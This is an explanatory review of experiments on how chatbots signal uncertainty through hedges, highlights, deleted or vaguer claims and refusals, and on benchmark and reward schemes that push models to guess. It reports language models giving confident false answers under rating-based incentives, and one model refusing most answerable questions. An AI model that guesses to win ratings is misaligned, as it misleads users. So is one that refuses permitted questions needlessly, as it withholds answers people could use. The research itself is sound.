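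An exchange on a mailing list for users of ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, shows one careful response to a low score. In *A question for GPI-anchored protein*, a biologist had modelled a pair of slime-mould proteins that help cells stick together. The ipTM was very low, and the biologist asked for advice rather than drawing a false conclusion, though people who ask for help are probably more careful than most. The person who replied ran the pair through four programs. Three of them (Boltz 2, OpenFold 3 and AlphaFold 3) gave scores of 0.16 to 0.23, which the person interpreted as no confidence in the contact. The likely cause was that only a few hundred similar sequences were known, when good predictions usually draw on thousands. The biologist had run the original prediction independently of the database, as anyone can with AlphaFold's public code. The database's filter therefore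 cannot stop people from seeing weak pairs, and those who produce their own see them without its cutoffs or labels.

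## Chatbots that answer and say how sure they are

AlphaFold gives its users a confidence score for every position in a protein, but a chatbot's users usually get only sentences, so any sign of doubt has to come from the wording. The simplest way to treat an uncertain answer is to keep it and add a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". The reader still gets the full answer, and an ideal reader could only benefit from the hedge. With real readers, the results depend mostly on whether the hedged answers are the ones that are wrong and whether people have another way to find the right answer.

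### Hedged answers to medical questions

In an early test, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw an AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from responses Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw answers without hedges. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

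| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Right on all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

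First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence, and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but they were too small to be statistically significant.

People who saw plain answers went along with the AI on 67% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 52% for people who saw first-person hedges. People without the AI got 35% of the same questions wrong, so the hedges removed a little under half of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. The group without the AI probably did best because they looked things up. They reported using a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 27% in the group that saw first-person hedges.

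Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, on right answers as often as on wrong ones, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges could still help, because the AI was wrong half the time and anything that made people more suspicious was likely to be useful.

With a better AI, random hedges would lower people's accuracy. Within the impersonal group, hedging an answer raised accuracy by 15.2 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 where the AI was right. By the same break-even calculation as for the wildlife predictions, the impersonal hedge would help only if the AI was right on fewer than about 57% of questions. First-person hedges had smaller effects, a gain of 8.4 points and a loss of 3.7, which put their break-even point at about 69%. If the AI was right 90% of the time, the impersonal hedge would lower accuracy by 9 points and the first-person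 hedge by 2.5. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react to a better AI in the same way.

First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them caught 44% of the errors in the unhedged answers, compared with 33% for both people who saw impersonal hedges and people who saw only plain answers. They were also less willing to use the system in future. When asked why the AI had hedged, 21% of them pointed to its own limitations, compared with 7% of those who read the impersonal version.

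### What a model's confidence is and what readers think it is

A random hedge is the worst case, but a model often has some internal signal of which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that signal reaches the reader. For multiple-choice questions, the signal was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The 301 participants read the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's probability.

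The researchers compared the two sets of estimates on expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and on the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well confidence ranks answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models scored 0.75 on multiple-choice questions (GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2) and 0.78 on trivia (a version of GPT-4o). People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Their calibration was also much worse than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how reliable the answers were.

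Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers of all three models, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's AUC for this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference that could be due to chance.

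Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence, "I am somewhat sure" for medium and "I am sure" for high. Participants had seen each question with one of these wordings regardless of the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. In those judgments, both gaps narrowed for all three models, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the model. No participant used a system whose wording always matched, so the estimate doesn't include anything people might learn from using one.

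Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. Across both models, when people chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers of their own. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the web. The fact-checkers and loan specialists described earlier also differed in whether they had another source of evidence, and a hedge, too, is of little use to someone without one.

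### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A hedge at the start covers everything that follows, yet one answer may contain several claims of differing reliability. In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions like those in the earlier experiment, again with an AI that was right on half. All of them saw the same text from GPT-4o mini, with links and a search panel beside it. A quarter saw no marks. The others saw one of three displays:

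- **Words:** red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.
- **Relations:** a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty figure.
- **Whole answer:** a single bar showing the uncertainty of the full response.

An asterisk in the table marks a significant difference from no marks.

| | No marks | Words | Relations | Whole answer |
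|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Right answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more, when a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that readers who see a few words in red may assume the rest is sound. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

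The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no marks. They were no more likely to agree with the AI and were less sure of their own answers. They may have treated studying the diagram as a form of checking, although all its figures came from the same model as the answer.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of where the marks go, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how the uncertainty figures were produced. One display used word probabilities, and the other two used the model's own stated estimates. A word's probability may also be low only because several words would have done equally well. The researchers deliberately left the figures uncalibrated to reflect what current systems could show, so better-calibrated figures might have led people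 to behave differently.

The bar for the whole answer did not lower agreement, although first-person hedges had done so two years earlier. These participants may have over-relied on the AI less to begin with. Even with no marks, they accepted only 52% of its wrong answers, the same share as Kim and colleagues' participants accepted with first-person hedges. Many said they already knew chatbots make mistakes, and the search panel was a constant reminder that they could check.

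### Whether the hedges fall on the mistakes

Chatbots' unprompted hedges are only loosely related to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. It asked each question once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

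When the detail was missing from the question, the five models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they had to guess what the question referred to, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Yet they hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27% and 22%). The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. Also, none of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

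An experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, shows how much the aim of a hedge matters. In recorded conversations, a person had described puzzle pieces to an AI (GPT-4.1), which then chose and placed them. The 210 participants read these conversations and said whether they would accept each move or step in, for instance by undoing it or asking the AI to explain. On these puzzles, the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Four of the five groups could not see which piece it had placed:

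| What the AI's message contained | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Original wording and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 36% of moves were right. Accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one counts as sound.

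No real system could produce the hedges in the third row, because the researchers used the correct answers to place them. A developer could build the hedges in the fourth row, which appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. That means 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the placement was hardly better than random. On the 13 right moves, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people who saw these hedges did no better than people who saw the description alone.

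Poorly placed hedges would do more harm if the AI were more accurate, as the calculation for the medical questions also showed. If 80% of the moves had been right and people had accepted them at the same rates, they would have made sound decisions 71% of the time with the description alone and 58% of the time with the description and the AI's own hedges. Part of that drop would be lost time rather than error, since people who ask the AI to explain a right move can still make it.

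The AI's description of its move deserves as much attention as its hedges. With the original wording, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Once they knew which piece the AI had placed, they could compare it with the instruction and catch mistakes the AI had made with high confidence.

### Learning what a signal means

People can correct a misleading signal for themselves if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds with an AI that said which colour of moving dots was more common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful evidence. The AI was right half the time in every group.

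| The AI's confidence | Right judgments, first 10 rounds | Right judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

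log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)].

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give its stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%.

After each round, b and w shift in proportion to the gap between the result and the participant's estimate. Suppose the AI states 50%, the participant's estimate is 65%, and the AI is wrong. The gap is −0.65. At the learning rate Li and Steyvers estimated for errors by the overconfident AI, 0.46, b falls by 0.30, and the participant now takes a stated 50% to mean about 58%. By the end, b was about −1.9 in the group with the overconfident AI, and those participants took a stated 50% to mean 13%. This was sensible, because an AI this overconfident was almost always wrong when it stated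 50%.

A reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the group that received it, 44% of participants did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

These conditions made learning easier. Participants always found out whether an answer was right, which chatbot users often don't. The confidence signal was also so informative that someone who knew how to read it could have been right 97% of the time, even when the stated confidence was too high or too low. Practice can teach people to adjust for confidence that runs ten points high, but it can't help much with hedges that have an AUC of 0.56, because they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

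Occasional misplaced confidence may also do more lasting damage than a steady bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up later. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" always matched the results, people learned to use them almost perfectly within about 20 rounds. Another group saw five wrong answers with confident phrases in the first 20 rounds, and its scores stayed lower in the remaining 30, although every phrase was by then accurate. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

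In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people whose AI understated its confidence gained less accuracy from its advice than people with a well-calibrated AI, because they failed to use some of that advice.

Only some of these experiments measured decisions. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues recorded final answers that they could mark right or wrong, and Zhou and colleagues recorded choices made for points. Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured trust, meaning how accurate people believed the AI was, and recorded participants' own answers only for the multiple-choice questions. Li and Steyvers measured only whether people thought the AI was right, and Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do. Of these studies, only Kim and colleagues' found that adding a hedge made people's final answers more accurate, and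 the AI in that study was wrong half the time.

### How often to hedge

A hedge is useful only if it tracks correctness and readers take it as a statement about the answer in front of them. In the medical experiment, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, which is the useful reading. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice. Readers have good reason to think so if nearly every answer carries the same phrase, because the phrase is then a general disclaimer.

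People can also take an unhedged answer as a confident one. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, participants who had not yet had any feedback relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on statements that began with something like "I'm certain". If a system hedges only some of its doubtful answers, readers may assume the rest are safe to rely on.

None of these experiments varied how often the chatbot hedged, but a calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. One version hedges 20% of its answers and another 90%.

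| | Hedge on 20% | Hedge on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong among the hedged | 120 (60%) | 195 (22%) |
| Wrong among the unhedged | 80 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Errors found by checking 200 hedged answers | 120 | about 43 |

The second version's hedges barely help a reader find errors, although it looks safer because it hedges nearly all of them. With time for 200 checks, a reader would find 40 errors by choosing answers at random, 43 by choosing answers that the second version hedged, and 120 by choosing answers hedged by the version that hedges less often.

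However, it is not enough for hedges to be rare. If this chatbot hedged at the rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, it would hedge about 138 answers. A user who checked them all would find 49 errors, compared with 28 from checking the same number at random, but would miss the 151 errors in answers without a hedge.

How often a chatbot should hedge also depends on how much time a mistake wastes. If a check takes two minutes and always finds the truth, and an uncaught error wastes five, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 40%. A sensible reader would check every hedged answer from the first version and none from the second, which leaves all 200 of the second version's errors uncaught. If an error wastes half an hour instead, checking is worthwhile above about 7%. The reader should then check everything from the first version, since even its unhedged answers are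 wrong 10% of the time, but can safely skip the second version's 100 unhedged answers. Frequent hedging therefore helps a little when mistakes waste a lot of time, mainly by identifying the few answers that need no check.

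## Chatbots that delete or refuse what they are unsure of

A hedged answer still contains the doubtful claim, but a chatbot can also withhold it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of a model that has written "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" and is unsure of the exact date. It could:

- delete the doubtful claim, leaving "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator";
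- replace it with a vaguer one, such as "born in 1897";
- refuse the whole question.

Refusing makes most sense when the answer is a single fact. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and refusing to write it because of one doubtful date would also withhold all the other claims.

### Deleting claims until the rest is probably right

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to delete claims so that everything left in an answer is true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They used conformal prediction, the method by which COMPOSER recognises unfamiliar patients. Their system goes through these steps:

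1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims. A sentence about Abraham Lincoln might yield one claim about his birthplace and another about his job.
2. The system scores each claim. In the method that worked best, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times. A claim gains a point for each new answer that supports it and loses one for each that contradicts it.
3. The developers repeat this for n questions and check every claim by hand. For each answer, they find the safe threshold, which is the score just high enough to exclude all its false claims.
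4. They sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the chance of error they will accept.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

The guarantee comes from ranking the thresholds. If the new question is of the same kind as the checked ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 thresholds, so the chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is at least k/(n + 1). With 49 checked questions and α at 20%, k is 40, so the chance is at least 40/50, or 80%. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but bad scores make the system delete more true claims along with the false ones.

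Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on three kinds of questions, with 50 of each kind. In the table, a fully correct answer is one with no false claims.

| | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions people had typed into Google | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

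GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and one that made fewer mistakes would lose fewer claims for the same target.

The new answer usually reads smoothly, which makes this a form of silent withholding. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist and an American football player. The filtered answer describes only the guitarist, so a reader looking for the football player would not learn that GPT-4 had listed him. The gap is easier to see in a mathematics example. GPT-4 had worked out one of three terms incorrectly, and the filter removed that step and left the term unevaluated, so a reader can tell what still needs doing.

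### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over all questions, so results on some topics can still be poor. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the filter to biographies by GPT-3.5 and found that it was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Their version evened out reliability by keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, and small groups get stricter thresholds and lose more claims. The system withholds most in the cases with the least data, as with the rare animals in the wildlife photographs.

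Cherian and colleagues also reduced the amount of deletion. On medical questions with a 90% target, the original scoring method kept only 24% of claims, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. They then let the target probability vary by question, setting it low enough each time to keep about 70% of the claims. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter had to delete almost all of its answer to reach 90% but could keep nearly all of it at 63%.

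The probabilities this version reported ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were right. This version is closer to showing an answer with a warning than to withholding it. But the 63% applies to the whole answer, so a reader knows that something in it may well be false but not which claim to check. Cherian and colleagues did not test what readers would do with the number.

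A strict target can also mislead, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and leaves a mistake in 10 of the other 40. It has met a 90% target, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are fully correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on models that had reference texts to work from, and found that at strict targets many answers came out empty or trivial. The guarantee also failed when new questions differed from the ones used to set the threshold, as they often will once a chatbot is in public use.

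### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Deleting Earhart's date of birth also deletes the year, which the model may have right. Goren and colleagues' system keeps as much detail as the model is confident about. It splits the answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For any claim rated below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The system uses the most specific version that clears the threshold and deletes the claim only if none does.

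With invented confidence scores and a threshold of 85%, the choice might look like this:

| Version of the claim | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 60% | too uncertain |
| Born in July 1897 | 80% | too uncertain |
| Born in 1897 | 95% | used |
| Born in the 1890s | 99% | vaguer than necessary |

By Blackwell's argument, an ideal reader who knows how the system works would prefer the vague claim "born in 1897" to a gap because, unlike the gap, it rules out every other year.

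To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues estimated how much information an answer still contained, based on how far each claim narrows down the people it could be about. "Born in London" fits millions of people, so it contains less information than a claim that fits a few hundred. Across five models and two sets of questions, making claims vaguer gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting them, by up to 36% on a standard summary measure.

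An automated fact-checker judged which claims were true, and it agreed fairly well with people on a sample of 500. But the experiment didn't include any readers. Someone who needs Earhart's exact birthday for a form can't use the year alone, however much information it contains by this measure. A vague claim also gives no sign that the model had a more precise version, so a reader may not realise there is anything to look up.

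### Do people trust an answer more when doubtful claims are hidden?

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested how 148 IBM employees responded when claims were deleted or made vague. Each person played a journalist and read four biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false. Participants could open the subject's Wikipedia page. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was true, and at the end they rated how trustworthy the system was.

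Everyone saw the biographies in one of five forms. The deleted claims left a mark, "[..]", so readers knew that something was missing.

| | Trust (1 to 5) | Right judgments | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False claims deleted | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False claims made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

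Trust was significantly higher in the last two groups than in the other three. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content is a promising way to build trust and may be better than highlighting it.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the filter made no mistakes. Human annotators had already marked every claim as true or false, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. The last two groups were right to trust the text more, since they read accurate biographies while everyone else read ones that were almost half wrong. But the result does not separate the effect of hiding claims from the effect of perfect fact-checking.

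A chatbot's own confidence is a much worse guide. The average biography had about 19 true claims and 15 false ones. Suppose a filter deletes 70% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. About 18 claims would remain, about 4 of them false. If readers trusted this text as much as they trusted the accurate one, they would be more likely to believe those 4.

The perfect filter also made the judgments easier. Every statement people judged came from the original biography, so any statement missing from the filtered text was false. People could do well by rejecting whatever it did not contain. With a real filter, many of the missing statements would be true.

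Even with these advantages, hiding claims did not clearly improve people's judgments. The scores of 86% and 90% were significantly higher than the 66% for highlighted false claims, but not significantly higher than the 78% for the original text. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

The poor result for highlighting is harder to explain. The highlights marked exactly the false claims, so anyone who relied on them should have been right almost every time. Readers may have misunderstood the colour or ignored it. They opened Wikipedia less often than the other groups, though this could be due to chance. The diagram of uncertain claims in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment also reduced checking.

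Participants did not rate the biographies with deletions as significantly less complete. Do and Geyer point out that the participants had never heard of the people described, so they could not have known if something important was missing. Do and Geyer suggest that general-purpose chatbots hide doubtful text but let readers reveal it by moving the mouse over the gap.

### Why people prefer a false answer to a refusal

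A refusal gives people nothing to use, and they rate it poorly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI system's responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question.

One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2 each and two groups saw 4 each. In every group, half of the remaining responses were true and half were false. Each refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. In two of the four groups that saw refusals, the refusals also gave a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

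| | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People in every group were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. They noticed a difference in quality, rating the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 and of true ones at about 3.9. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many of them probably thought the false answers were partly right. The experiment therefore does not show that people like answers they know to be false. They were also rating answers to questions they had not asked, and wrong answers had no consequences for them.

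Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare. It raised satisfaction by 0.68 points among people who saw 2 refusals, but by 0.18 points among those who saw 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Other wordings might work better. Do and Geyer describe an experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) in which plain refusals frustrated people more than refusals that offered something related, as in "While I can't provide specifics on A, I can discuss B".

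Although people disliked individual refusals, at the end they rated the five systems about equally on qualities such as competence and usefulness. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who most want a chatbot to answer everything may also be the most likely to be misled by its mistakes.

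Nahar and colleagues found that when a system refused some questions, people rated the accuracy of its other answers about the same as when it didn't, whether those answers were true or false. They found no sign that refusals made the other answers more believable, as they might if they made the system seem more careful.

However, the researchers placed the refusals at random, and half of the remaining answers were still false, so people who did not believe those answers any more were right. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time, but the experiment could not test that.

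### What happens when developers train on user ratings

Developers often train chatbots to produce responses that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nahar and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to guess, and their figures suggest the incentive could be strong. Even in the case most favourable to refusing, where refusals are rare and come with a reason, a true answer scores 1.86 points higher than a refusal, and a false answer scores 1.08 points higher.

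The threshold rule assumed that a wrong output is worse than silence, but in these ratings it is better. If the model is right with probability p, guessing beats refusing by

1.86p + 1.08(1 − p),

which is positive for every value of p, including zero. A model trained only on these ratings would learn to answer every question, however unlikely it was to be right. To make refusing the better choice below 75% confidence, developers would have to subtract about 6.7 points for each false answer, which is more than the whole five-point scale. They would also have to find out which answers were false, and user ratings are a poor guide to that.

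Nahar and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings from their experiment, and developers can use other signals, including checks of whether answers are correct. The calculation also assumes that people would rate answers in real conversations as they did in the experiment. Someone who relied on a false answer and later discovered the mistake might give it a much lower rating, but most chatbots either ask for a rating immediately or don't ask for one.

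### When a chatbot refuses too much

People are sometimes right to be dissatisfied with refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite a test called HalluLens in which Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, had the lowest error rate of any model tested on one set of factual questions, counting only the questions it answered. The rate was low partly because the model refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

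Whether so many refusals do more harm than good depends on how often the model would have been right and on what people do next. On the medical questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had only a web search did about 32 points better than people who saw the AI's plain answers where the AI was wrong, and about 11 points worse where it was right. By this rough estimate, withholding an answer helps more than it harms when the answer has less than about a 75% chance of being right.

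By this estimate, a chatbot should refuse medical questions like these when its confidence is below about 75% and answer them otherwise. The estimate assumes that people respond to a refusal as they would to having no AI, but the hospital clinicians did not do so when a system withheld its predictions. It also leaves out the time people spend searching. The threshold would be much lower for someone with no other source, because a refusal leaves that person with only their own guess.

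## Training and scoring language models to answer or abstain

Like user ratings, benchmarks can encourage a chatbot to guess. These are standard tests with known answers that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess can gain a point and can't lose one, a model scores best by never abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the scoring of language models to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, in which a sensible student fills in every blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Those nine include Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth uses a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. Judging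 by its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims.

### Where the guesses come from

A language model first learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. For example, a model cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it can know only the birthdays it has seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. They estimate how many facts never appear from the share that appear once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

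A finished chatbot need not make these errors. A program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood. Models also tend to be fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, and later training can make their calibration worse. Many models may therefore start with the information they need to abstain, then go through training and testing that reward them for answering anyway.

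Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer does not always work. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each benchmark question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth

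p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is the threshold rule from the first section worked backwards, from the threshold to the cost of an error:

- at a target of 50%, the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point;
- at 75%, it is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula);
- at 90%, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on those 40. The other guesses and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

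| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Earlier tests of language models have done so too, but mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want it stated because the right level of caution depends on the penalty, so no single model could do best under every penalty if the instructions leave it out. If they state a confidence target, meaning how confident the model should be before it answers, one model can adapt to different targets. Testers can check whether it does by asking the same questions at several targets. At a 90% target, the model should answer fewer questions than at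 50%, and more than 90% of its answers should be right.

They also want the change made to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate test for false statements would have little effect if a dozen better-known tests still rewarded guessing.

The proposal has some gaps, most of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies so much between users that Kalai and colleagues settle for confidence targets that are clear but somewhat arbitrary. Scoring an answer as right, wrong or absent works better for a date than for a biography in which 3 of 30 claims are false. Web search does not remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues also did not train a model under the new scoring, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

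### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Other researchers have trained models with similar incentives. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a two-way reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, with a three-way reward, which gives 0 to abstentions and −1 to wrong answers.

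Suppose a model attempts a question twice, abstaining once and giving a false answer once. Under the two-way reward, both attempts earn −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under the three-way reward, abstaining earns more than the average of −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely and the false answer less likely. If one of the attempts is right, it earns more than abstaining, so training favors it over abstaining. During training with the three-way reward, abstention became more common on questions where no attempt was right and less common where at least one was.

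If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention earns a, answering pays only when p − (1 − p) > a, or

p > (1 + a)/2.

When the reward for abstaining, a, is 0, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Raising a to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%, and raising it to 0.8 moves it to 90%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

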